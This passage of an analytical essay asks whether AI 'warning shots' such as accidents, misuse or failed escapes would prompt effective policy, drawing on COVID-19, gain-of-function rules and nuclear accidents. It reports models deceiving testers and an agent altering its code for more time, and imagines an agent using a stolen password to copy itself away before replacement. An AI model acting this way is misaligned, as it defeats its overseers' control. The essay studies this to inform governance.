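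The first part of this would be true of almost any alarm. The most easily frightened people tend to speak first, including about dangers that everyone later takes seriously. The disputed part is whether dismissing an early alarm makes a later one less effective. In August 2025, before the more serious incidents of 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that the world had responded with "a collective shrug" to several incidents that people once said would count as warnings. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had deceived their testers, and an automated researcher from Sakana AI had tried to change its own code to give itself more time.

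The Lemoine effect would explain that lack of response, but people may also have judged each incident separately and found it harmless. Better evidence for the effect would be a serious incident that people ignored because they had already dismissed a minor one. But a series of increasingly damaging failures can also convince people who could explain away the first.

### A clumsy escape attempt

Suppose an AI agent is doing software work on a company's closed network and learns that engineers will replace it within a week. It uses a stolen password to copy itself to a rented server, but the server runs out of storage halfway through. Staff notice the unexplained bill the next morning and delete the partial copy, and nobody is hurt.

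This is a warning shot under Carlsmith's definition but not under the Effective Altruism Forum's. Under Kokotajlo's, it depends on how sceptics react. The argument from failed attempts predicts this kind of event, and it could come early enough to leave years for a response. But the weakness that made the escape fail also makes it easy to dismiss. Sceptics could say that the model was imitating science fiction or that the password should have been better protected. The company could change its passwords and retrain the model until staff saw no more attempts, but the model might only have learned to hide them.

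Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by recreating the episode. If, across many differently worded tests, the agent tried to escape whenever it expected to be replaced, a one-off imitation of fiction would be a less convincing explanation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how to set up controlled scenarios that would be convincing in this way. Such experiments could provide a warning without a disaster, but a system that recognised the test could behave well and give false reassurance.

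### A large accident without hostile intent

Concealment is much less of a problem with accidents, because a system does not choose to make a mistake. Accidents could also come from a fairly weak system or even a well-aligned one. A deadly AI accident before superintelligence therefore seems more likely than a failed takeover, but it may be harder to interpret.

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, imagines an AI that controls machines in intensive care units. It kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise costs and suffering. It is not hostile to humanity and has no plan to seize power. The news arrives one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause,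 much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still following the story are arguing about end-of-life care.

Elmore concludes that a disaster becomes a warning only if people already understand what it would mean. The story is invented, so it shows how confusion could arise but not how likely it is. Investigators might find the cause within days, particularly if all the hospitals used the same supplier.

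Even then, the lesson would depend on what caused the deaths. In Elmore's example, the AI pursued a goal its developers had specified badly, which is close to what pessimists fear from superintelligence. If a broken sensor had instead indicated that the patients were already dead, just as many people would have died, but the accident would be evidence of unreliable equipment. A more capable AI might have noticed the error, so the accident could even make faster AI development look like the remedy.

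### Slow harm with no single event

Some harms might never produce a moment of alarm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk is the possibility that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event triggers an irreversible collapse.

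Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals can attack power grids through insecure household devices. Mass surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems make one another worse, so a shock that a healthier society could have survived may cause collapse.

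In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) had already described a related danger, a slow catastrophe in which AI helps society pursue goals that are easy to measure at the expense of more important ones that are not. AI systems that seek influence may also emerge and could quickly make the situation much worse. A path to catastrophe can therefore be accumulative at first and decisive at the end, with a slow decline leading to a sudden loss of control.

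The argument from failed attempts hardly applies to accumulative risk, which need not involve any attempt that could fail. Kasirzadeh's scenario contains many alarming events, but a power cut or a wave of redundancies warns people about power grids or jobs, not about how weak the whole society has become. Partial recoveries can also hide the overall trend, and the final shock comes too late to be a warning.

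People can also get used to each step of a gradual change. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls this "frog boiling" and cites armed robots as an example. Drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 caused regional outrage but no lasting response. When Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines in April 2026, the press covered such attacks as defence-industry news.

For slow harm, the closest thing to a warning shot may be a measurement. Governments could track, for example, how often automated systems fail together or how many essential services can still run without AI, and agree beforehand what level would require action. Kasirzadeh notes that choosing these thresholds would take expert judgement and regular revision. An agreed threshold would help with Gwern's problem, because people would have already agreed on what the evidence meant before it arrived. But a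 measurement is much easier to ignore than a disaster, and officials could still move the threshold when they reached it.

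## What it takes for a warning to produce effective action

People may see a warning in time and still do nothing useful. They may blame something other than AI, lose interest, or adopt measures that do not reduce the larger danger. The 2026 essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight criteria that an event will probably have to meet to prompt restraints strong enough to prevent an existential catastrophe.

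### Eight criteria

| Criterion | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually occurs |
| Timely | It comes while people can still prevent the catastrophe |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression |
| Sudden | The harm comes quickly enough for people to experience a single moment |
| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what the audience thought plausible |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it |
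| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development |
| Response available | Well-placed advocates have a workable policy ready |

Several of these criteria depend on the audience as much as on the event. A cyberattack that astonishes a senator may not surprise a security engineer. Attribution depends on what people believe, so an accident they wrongly blame on AI could meet that criterion. The last criterion depends mostly on what advocates have done beforehand, so the essay leaves it out when grading particular events.

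If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each criterion, and the criteria were independent, it would have only a 17% chance of meeting all eight (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). But the criteria are not independent, since a sudden disaster is more likely to be shocking. They are also not all strictly necessary, as the essay allows that society might recognize the danger without a sudden event and that good rules might come from many small steps. The list is more useful for finding where a particular event would fall short than for calculating the chance that some event will succeed.

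### An AI-assisted pandemic

A pandemic started with AI's help would be shocking, sudden and, for most people, unexpected. It is also plausible, because the best AI systems can already help more people develop dangerous pathogens, companies' safeguards are imperfect, and nobody can reliably safeguard a model that anyone can download and modify.

The main weakness of an AI-assisted pandemic as a warning is that it would be hard to attribute to AI. Investigators would first have to find its origin. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began, and nobody has established where the 1918 influenza came from. Investigators would then have to show that AI had made a real difference, although the pathogen might carry no sign of this.

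An AI company's records could help, but companies may keep old conversations only if their software flagged them as dangerous. Safeguards that failed to stop an attacker may also have failed to flag the conversation. An attacker could also split the work among several accounts and models, or use a downloaded model that no company monitors. A company that did find the evidence might prefer to hide it.

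The essay may be too pessimistic here, because police can find evidence that epidemiologists cannot. The attacker might boast about the attack or leave the conversations on a laptop. But that evidence could take months to emerge, and by then many people would have settled on another explanation.

Governments coping with a severe pandemic would also have little attention to spare for AI policy, while AI companies might carry on much as before. People could then lose time in which they might have prevented something worse.

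### An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure

Attackers could instead use AI agents to shut down a region's water or power supply. Cyberattacks have caused similar disruptions without modern AI. In 2015, one cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and in 2021, another led Colonial Pipeline to stop sending fuel to the southeastern United States. More recently, attackers used AI agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Defenders with equally capable AI might find and repair weaknesses first, but it is unclear which side will benefit more.

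Past cyberattacks suggest that people react more to disruption of their daily lives than to an attack's technical sophistication. The Colonial Pipeline attack caused fuel queues and panic buying, although the attackers never reached the systems that controlled the pipeline. The attack on Ukraine's grid was more sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security community.

An AI attack is less likely to surprise people than a pandemic. Experts and films have warned of such attacks for years, and if small ones become steadily more common, people may get used to them. To surprise people, an attack would probably have to do exceptional damage or reveal an unexpected level of AI ability.

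Investigators could link an infrastructure attack to AI more easily, however. In the Mexican case, the attackers changed their code so fast that they were clearly using AI agents, and in a separate case in 2025, Anthropic detected the misuse of its own model. But according to the essay, attackers will almost certainly use AI in the next infrastructure attack. Once nearly every attacker uses AI, its involvement will be weak evidence that it made the attack possible, and people may find it no more remarkable than the use of a computer. If a hostile country were responsible, people might also be angry at that country and hardly think about AI.

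### When alarm becomes demand for more AI

Both disasters could make people want more AI. Researchers would probably use it to develop treatments during a pandemic, and officials might want it to screen orders for synthetic DNA afterwards. When Anthropic disclosed the 2025 misuse of its model, it argued that the abilities that helped the attackers were also essential for defence. In the bioterrorism example from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the company could say that the terrorist tricked its AI only because the AI was too stupid, and that the solution is to make it smarter.

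Military uses are even less likely to cause a backlash. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%, so people who see footage of these robots may want their own army to have them. A demonstration in which one drone defeated ten others would frighten generals, and many would respond by ordering that drone for their own forces.

These reactions can be reasonable. If AI is good at finding security faults, using it to find them is a sensible response to cyberattacks. A government could install AI defences in every power station and still forbid companies to train more capable systems. But officials might treat the defences as a complete answer, or companies might use the demand for them to justify building more powerful AI.

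The essay concludes that quite possibly no warning shot will produce an appropriate response. The cases it analyses in detail only partly support this, because they all involve people using AI as a tool or weapon. It also lists events it does not assess, such as someone catching an AI copying itself out of its developer's control. Such an event would be much easier to attribute to the AI itself, and a more intelligent AI would be a less convincing remedy for one that disobeys its owners. The event might still make little impression if nobody was hurt. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the words "warning shot" for a 2026 incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

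### How large an accident

A larger disaster would be harder to ignore, but it is also less likely to happen. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines this trade-off in a study of how humanity could survive advanced AI. In one scenario, accidents lead the world to ban research into more powerful systems. Small accidents will probably happen but probably won't cause a ban. Larger accidents, if they happen, are more likely to cause a ban, unless they are so large that few people are left to benefit from it.

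For accidents of a given size,

P(accident and ban) = P(accident) × P(ban | accident)

where P(ban | accident) is the chance that such an accident leads to a ban if it occurs. Suppose there is a 95% chance of an accident that kills a few people, and a 0.5% chance that it would lead to a ban. An accident that kills thousands has a 20% chance of happening and a 15% chance of leading to a ban, while one that kills hundreds of millions has a 1% chance of happening and a 70% chance of leading to a ban. Multiplying each pair gives about 0.5%, 3% and 0.7%, so the middle size offers the best hope. But if an accident that kills thousands had only a 2% chance of causing a ban, its figure would fall to 0.4%, and the enormous disaster would offer the best hope. These numbers are invented. They show that someone who expects accidents to save humanity has to say how large those accidents would be and how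 people would respond to them.

The number of deaths a technology causes is, alone, a poor predictor of how people will respond to it. Cappelen and colleagues note that air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet no country has banned cars. They give two further conditions for an accident to promote a ban. It must be clear that an AI system caused the accident, and people must not think they could easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. People will always be tempted to blame human error, or to remove one faulty feature and carry on.

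The condition about easy fixes adds to the eight criteria because an accident could be sudden, shocking and plainly due to AI, yet lead only to a software update. That would be a mistake only if the update didn't work. One reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argued that accidents are useful mainly because engineers can study them and prevent similar ones, as happens after plane crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that AI companies cannot yet do this, because they retrain a misbehaving model without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. If they are right, an accident could leave people overconfident.

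Accidents could also help people agree on what to ban. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an accident might create a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it with little negotiation. After an AI agent crashed a stock exchange, for example, a ban on AI agents that trade without supervision would be an obvious choice. Rival countries might accept such a ban more easily than a general halt, but it would do little about superintelligence.

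### Whether people must already understand the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares share Elmore's view that a warning works only on people who already understand the danger. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* supports this with the hospital story and Elmore's own reaction to ChatGPT. Elmore had long followed arguments about whether a machine could use language as people do, and knew that many linguists expected this to require built-in rules of grammar. When ChatGPT held a conversation without them, Elmore concluded that AI more capable than humans would arrive within a lifetime, and months later left a job in another field to found the campaign group PauseAI US. Elmore compares the earlier reading to a row of dominoes that ChatGPT only had to knock over.

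Elmore therefore recommends teaching people a general view of the danger instead of one detailed scenario. Somebody who has heard only about rogue laboratory robots may not recognise the same danger in a hospital system that kills its patients. The general view can be as simple as PauseAI's, which is that AI abilities have outrun safety and oversight, so developers should stop until these catch up. A person who holds this view would know to ask for a pause after an accident, even without knowing whether misuse or the AI's own goals caused it.

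The evidence for a strict version of this claim is thin. Elmore's change of career is one case, and many people used ChatGPT without reacting the same way, including some who knew just as much about the subject and some who founded AI companies. Knowledge evidently makes a strong reaction possible but doesn't determine what it will be. In a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Mowl summarises a related finding by the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the American government's agenda. Kingdon found that policymakers' personal experiences and powerful public symbols tended to reinforce existing concerns and seldom put an issue on the agenda by themselves. This supports Elmore's general point, though it concerns people in and around government more than the public.

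Preparing people for a warning seems to conflict with the criterion that the warning must be unexpected. If campaigners convince everyone that AI agents will soon attack a power grid, nobody will be surprised when they do. Preparation and surprise are compatible only if people learn what an event would mean while still thinking it unlikely. A minister who says that AI systems would never coordinate against their owners, but that it would be alarming if they did, is ready to be alarmed if it happens. Hearing every day for five years that it is about to happen may instead leave the minister bored by the subject.

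### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined natural disasters and industrial accidents, and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate discussion in their field. Interest groups can also mobilise in response, and often try to widen or contain the issue. Campaigners would presumably present an AI accident as a sign of what more powerful systems might do, while the company behind the system would describe it as a fault in one product.

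More discussion doesn't guarantee new laws. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that the results varied with the kind of disaster. The highly visible damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, whose effects were less tangible, had less influence on a debate that was already polarised.

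Kingdon's account of policymaking explains why attention to a problem so often produces no action. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises the account as three separate streams running through the political system at the same time: the problems people notice, the policies experts have worked out, and what politicians are willing to do. A disaster mainly affects which problems people notice. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that the streams must come together in a "window of opportunity", when people are paying attention, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have the motive and opportunity to choose it. Many windows open, but most close before anyone uses them. Attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so somebody usually has to prepare one beforehand.

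Some proposals for AI are already available. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, contains draft terms for halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe uses of AI. A draft does not fully meet the eighth criterion, which also requires that advocates have access to officials and that officials regard the proposal as legitimate.

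Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, recommend preparing governments for a crisis as well as preparing treaty texts. They want AI safety institutes to have legal authority that they can use in a crisis under conditions agreed in advance, and they want tested procedures for shutting models down. They conclude from one financial crisis, one cyberattack and one pandemic that a response works best when it can draw on existing institutions and expertise, though three cases are too few to show how often this is true. They also warn that the rules crises often produce are not reliably good.

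A crisis may allow officials to enact a policy they had already prepared, even if it has little to do with the crisis. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some American officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and used the attacks as an excuse, although the terrorists were based mainly in Afghanistan. They think a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials were ready. But the example should also worry them, because it suggests that a well-prepared group can succeed whether or not its policy addresses the problem. AI companies and armed forces will also have proposals ready. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels alone in 2025.

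Policymakers also need to know what to put in the rules. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that much stronger action would require better evidence of imminent danger and "enough specificity about the danger to formulate rules". That specificity is hard to combine with the condition that no easy fix is apparent. When investigators can explain an accident more precisely, it is easier to write a rule against it, but also easier to believe that a small correction will be enough.

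Cairney (2017) observes that the concepts in Kingdon's theory are flexible enough to fit most situations, and that most scholars apply them superficially. This limits how much the theory can predict, because almost any failure to act can look afterwards like a window that closed too soon. The theory gives good reasons to prepare, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an AI accident is to lead to a ban.

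An opportunity to act might also arise without a disaster. *AI 185 preference cascade* recounts that in September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and issued a public warning, which greatly increased existing alarm about AI killing everyone. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The resignation may not have caused the bill, and introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, but the episode shows that public discussion can change quickly without any deaths.

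### The Crucial Scenario

If accidents can lead to a ban on AI development, preventing an accident could also prevent the ban. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with what they call the Crucial Scenario. In 2030, a safety measure stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development. By 2040, AI companies have built a system that can bypass the old safety measure, and it destroys humanity. Without the measure, the city would have been lost in 2030, but the world might have banned further research and survived.

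One proposal, "accident leveraging", is to raise the chance that an accident or near accident leads to a ban on research into potentially dangerous systems. Much of this work is compatible with preventing as many accidents as possible. Campaigners could, for instance, draft laws beforehand and argue after an accident that the whole industry was responsible, not just one careless company.

Another part of the proposal is harder to reconcile with prevention. A licensing system requires a company to show that a model is safe before releasing it, while a liability system lets the company release the model but makes it pay for any damage. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer liability, because it is less likely to prevent accidents. However, a licensing agency would have staff who understood the technology and the power to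 stop a release. Wilkinson and colleagues want institutions of this kind in place before a crisis, so licensing could make an effective response more likely even as it made accidents rarer.

Elmore objects that hoping for disasters is callous and distracts people from trying to prevent them. One reader suggested hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead, since policymakers may become unusually attentive without anyone being harmed. This answers the objection to hoping for disasters, but not the objection to withholding a safeguard, which would mean letting people die in order to influence the survivors. Cappelen and colleagues do not recommend withholding safeguards as a general rule. They say that preventing a particular accident avoids its direct harm and may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

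The argument for allowing an accident is tempting because a very small reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh the deaths. Suppose the accident would kill 100,000 people and extinction would kill eight billion. Counting only these lives, allowing the accident would save more people than it killed if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or one in 80,000. The argument is unreliable because nobody can estimate the political effect of an accident that precisely or be sure of its direction. If the accident had a 2% chance of causing a lasting ban but a 3% chance of starting a military race that raised the risk by as much as the ban would have lowered it, allowing the accident would kill 100,000 people and make extinction more likely.

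The plan could also fail if people learned that safety researchers had knowingly withheld a safeguard. They might blame the researchers instead of AI for the disaster, and reasonably stop trusting them, even when a later warning was genuine. Fake accidents, which Cappelen and colleagues mention as another way a ban could come about, carry the same risk.

The Crucial Scenario also assumes that an averted disaster changes nobody's mind. But the company could publish what the system tried to do and let independent experts examine the evidence. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a near accident might be enough to produce a ban. A near accident would probably make less of an impression than a ruined city, and the company would have a commercial reason to present it as proof that its safety measures worked. Governments could reduce that problem by requiring companies to report near accidents.

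## What past disasters show about learning from warnings

Optimists about AI point out how drastically people changed their lives within a few weeks when COVID-19 spread in early 2020, while pessimists point out how little governments did afterwards to prevent another pandemic. Both can be right, because people can respond well to a danger that has already arrived and still fail to prepare for the next one.

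### How strongly people reacted to COVID-19

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a 2020 LessWrong essay, argues that governments and individuals react to imminent danger more strongly than many people expect, although the reaction fades once the danger seems less close. The essay calls this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a Terry Pratchett joke meaning "We who are about to die don't want to". The effect is nearly a mirror image of sleepwalk bias, but the evidence for it is better in one respect, because it includes forecasts people recorded beforehand.

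On March 1, 2020, the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai predicted that half the world would catch the coronavirus and that 190 to 760 million people would die. Within months, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1%. On March 19, the economist Robin Hanson warned people not to have high hopes if their government copied only a few surface features of China's policy. Two months later, countries including New Zealand and Germany had controlled their first outbreaks without copying China's harshest measures. Behavioural scientists advising the British government were almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown well enough, but compliance was higher than expected.

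Some of this pessimism also came from early data suggesting that 10 to 20% of infected people would need hospital treatment. An Imperial College researcher later put the figure at 4.4%. This overestimate inflated forecasts of deaths, but it doesn't explain why people wrongly expected that governments wouldn't impose lockdowns or that the public wouldn't obey them. The essay selects forecasts that were too gloomy, so it can't show how common the error was. Professional forecasters had consistently expected fewer than 10 million deaths.

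The essay cites evidence about R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Without precautions, R was about 3 or 4. In countries with little coordinated policy, such as the United States, it hovered around 1, where an outbreak neither grows nor shrinks. The essay explains this as a control system, like a thermostat, in which people stayed at home when cases rose and went out again when cases fell. Government planning could lower R further, as lockdowns did when they brought it down to between 0.6 and 0.8 in Europe and to about 0.4 in Wuhan.

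A strong reaction can still be too weak for the danger. If R₀ is the value of R without precautions and *c* is the share of infections that precautions prevent, then

R = R₀ × (1 − *c*)

Suppose frightened people prevent 60% of infections. A virus with an R₀ of 2 has an R of 0.8 and dies out. A virus with an R₀ of 3 has an R of 1.2 and keeps spreading slowly. A virus with an R₀ of 8 still has an R of 3.2, and a single case leads to more than 100,000 new infections in the tenth round of transmission. The essay also says that the actual American response would have fully contained a virus with an R₀ of 1.5 to 2 but would clearly have failed against one with an R₀ of 8.

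The later course of the pandemic supports a modest version of the argument. Most of the world's population probably caught the virus eventually, so Dai was too optimistic about infections. But the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, far fewer than Dai predicted, though more than the professional forecasters did. Deaths were lower than Dai predicted partly because many people avoided infection until vaccines became available, starting in December 2020. The delay was so valuable because scientists used it to develop those vaccines. A last-minute halt to AI development would similarly do much more good if researchers used it to make progress on alignment.

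### Where the argument stops

The essay describes the effect as a brake that people apply late, and doesn't claim that they plan well. Governments did little about COVID-19 in January and February 2020, when acting would have been easiest. The essay says the effect will not help with dangers that require preparation or action that people have no immediate incentive to take. It also suggests that people may react more strongly to disease, which they remember and instinctively find disgusting, than to an unfamiliar technological threat. People also need to know how dangerous things currently are, which may be difficult where they do not trust the same sources of information.

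One reader added that staying at home served people's own interests as well as the public's, because it immediately lowered their own risk whatever their neighbours did. If that was why so many did it, we can learn little from their reaction about how people would respond to dangers they can escape only by cooperating.

The essay imagines the same pattern with AI. Over a couple of years, warning signs increase slightly every day while officials insist there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly, for no obvious reason, and governments impose bans and restrictions "right before the crisis hits" or when it is already too late. Another reader thought such late restrictions would last only a few years, because better algorithms would let developers get more out of the computing power they already had.

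The essay also cites a possible answer to the problem of survivorship from Anders Sandberg, who studies existential risk. If nuclear near misses usually ended in war, and war at the height of the Cold War would have killed everyone, then survivors should find few near misses in the years with the largest arsenals. They find roughly the opposite. Sandberg considers this mildly reassuring, since it suggests that people tend to stop at the last moment. But the inference holds only if war would have left no survivors, and many nuclear wars would have left some.

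### Soares's argument from virus research

In 2022 Nate Soares argued that the response to the Covid-19 pandemic was a bad sign for AI. A year earlier, he had urged people in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to work on government policy on biological risks as practice for AI. The obvious test was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new species. Some of these experiments could start a pandemic if the pathogen escaped.

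Soares thought restricting this research should have been easy. Few scientists do it, governments often pay for it, and the world had just suffered a pandemic that cost trillions of dollars. Yet in his view the campaigners had achieved almost nothing. AI companies have far stronger financial reasons to carry on, and the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Anyone who expects governments to act sensibly after an AI warning must therefore explain why good advisers would have so much more influence in, say, 2041 than they had in 2021.

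The argument does not depend on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists still dispute. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument and contend that even a remote chance of a laboratory origin should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. They add that the pandemic may have made a ban harder by turning the subject into a partisan dispute.

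One reply was that a single failure is weak evidence. The easier the task was, the stronger the evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that governments are capable of responding well to an AI warning. If capable governments had a 40% chance of restricting virus research by 2022, and incapable ones had a 10% chance, the failure lowers the estimate from 30% to 22%. If capable governments had a 90% chance, it lowers the estimate to about 5%. Soares's conclusion requires something like the 90% assumption, which people who work on legislation doubt because they often allow six to ten years for a major reform.

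Other critics replied that governments can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. They cited Y2K, the tracking of dangerous asteroids, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. A defender of Soares answered that controlling AI is harder than any of these, so a plan that relies on governments needs them to perform better than they ever have. The defender added that the pandemic gave campaigners a rare chance to show they could improve governments that much, and they did not. This defence is reasonable but rests mostly on the claim that AI is a harder problem than any before it. Someone who rejects that claim can accept everything Soares wrote about viruses and remain fairly hopeful.

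Critics also disputed the claim that nothing had worked. One who had followed British policy during the pandemic thought that officials were easy to influence and that too few people were trying. In the United States, Congress dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a large spending bill, though smaller sums were still under discussion. Another critic asked whether Soares would become more hopeful if the government restricted gain-of-function research within the next year.

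### What governments did next

On May 5, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace an earlier policy due to take effect the next day. Officials missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told the magazine Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The government released its policy on July 28, 2026.

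The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is a substantial measure. It prohibits federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

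But the policy does not stop all of the research. According to a footnote, stopping all such work by American organisations would require new legislation. Institutions without federal funding are only strongly encouraged to follow similar procedures. Purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents, generally remains legal. The wider rules on laboratory safety are also unfinished. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, published a draft for comment in August 2026 (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

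Scientists disagree about whether the restrictions are well aimed. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the broad definitions would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thought the policy could be too lax or too severe. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report that quotes Lipsitch, adds that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

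The policy also owes much to the belief that the virus came from a laboratory. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* describes that belief as the rationale for the 2025 order. The order came from an administration that blamed a laboratory, whereas Soares had hoped that uncertainty about the origin would be enough to prompt a response. Investigators might be equally unsure whether AI caused a disaster, and the response could then depend on which party was in power.

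In October 2014, the United States paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS after accidents with anthrax and other pathogens at federal laboratories. The pause came within months of the accidents, even though they had caused no outbreak. The government lifted it in December 2017. A small accident can evidently prompt faster action than an enormous disaster when everyone agrees on what happened and officials can act without new legislation.

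The international response has been slower. In May 2025, after more than three years of talks, WHO's member states adopted the world's first Pandemic Agreement. The United States did not take part in the final negotiations, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The agreement requires countries to strengthen their plans for preventing pandemics (WHO, 2025). These plans should cover laboratory safety, through measures such as better training, but only as each country's laws and resources allow, and the agreement does not ban particular experiments.

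The agreement isn't yet in force either. Countries cannot sign it until they settle an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies make from them. Sixty countries must then ratify it (PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas, 2025). In May 2026, governments extended the talks by a year (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, *WHA79*, 2026). Developing countries insist on legally binding benefits in return for the pathogens they share. In November, governments reaffirmed that they would finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), more than seven years after the pandemic began.

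Soares's description of American policy is therefore out of date, but the description of international policy still holds. The delay would matter even if every country eventually agreed. A response that takes six years might be adequate for pandemics, which are rare, but AI can change a lot in six years.

### Accidents that seemed to end a technology

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that accidents have sometimes halted a technology and give airships and nuclear power as possible examples. Both industries had serious problems before their most famous accidents.

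The German airship Hindenburg caught fire in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 36 people. Cappelen and colleagues write that the disaster ended the development of airships. It did end regular passenger flights, but Britain had already given up large airships after the R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people. The US Navy had lost the Akron in 1933, with 73 deaths, and the Macon in 1935. Aeroplanes were also becoming serious competitors. Pan American began carrying passengers across the Pacific in 1936 and across the Atlantic in 1939, much faster than an airship could. Germany still completed another giant airship in 1938, but the United States refused to sell the helium that would have made it safer.

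The earlier airship crashes were also accidents, which suggests that a series of disasters can help end the use of a technology. But the public gave up little by abandoning airships, because a faster alternative was about to replace them anyway.

Cappelen and colleagues write that nobody has built a nuclear power plant from scratch in the United States since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, although the accident injured nobody. If they mean reactors, this is false. Utilities finished about fifty reactors after 1979, though they had started most of them before the accident. Builders started two entirely new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2013, and these entered service in 2023 and 2024. Cappelen and colleagues could reply that Vogtle already had two older reactors, so the plant was not new. But the company TerraPower broke ground for a plant on a new site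 in Wyoming in 2024.

The long gap in new reactor projects began before the accident at Three Mile Island. Orders peaked in the early 1970s, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after that year's oil crisis, while construction costs and interest rates rose. The last orders before the gap came in 1978. The accident therefore cannot have caused the collapse in orders, though it probably made a recovery harder.

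The accident also affected plants under construction. Regulators demanded expensive changes and required emergency plans for the surrounding area. On Long Island, the local government refused to cooperate with an evacuation plan for the nearly finished Shoreham plant, and the utility agreed in 1989 to close it before it had operated commercially. The accident gave opponents a new way to stop a project, which may have been more important than the fear it caused.

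The Chernobyl explosion of 1986 was far worse, but countries responded to it differently. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy closed its remaining plants. France continued to build reactors. The Soviet authorities kept the other three reactors at Chernobyl running, and Ukraine closed the last one only in 2000. Construction starts worldwide had already peaked in the mid-1970s, and Austrians had voted in 1978, before either accident, not to open a finished plant. Chernobyl strengthened existing opposition in some countries but had much less effect where the government was committed to nuclear power.

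Germany's reaction to the Fukushima accident in 2011 fits the same pattern. In 2002, Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and in 2010 it had weakened that law, so after the accident it could return to a plan that officials and voters already knew. It closed its last reactors in 2023.

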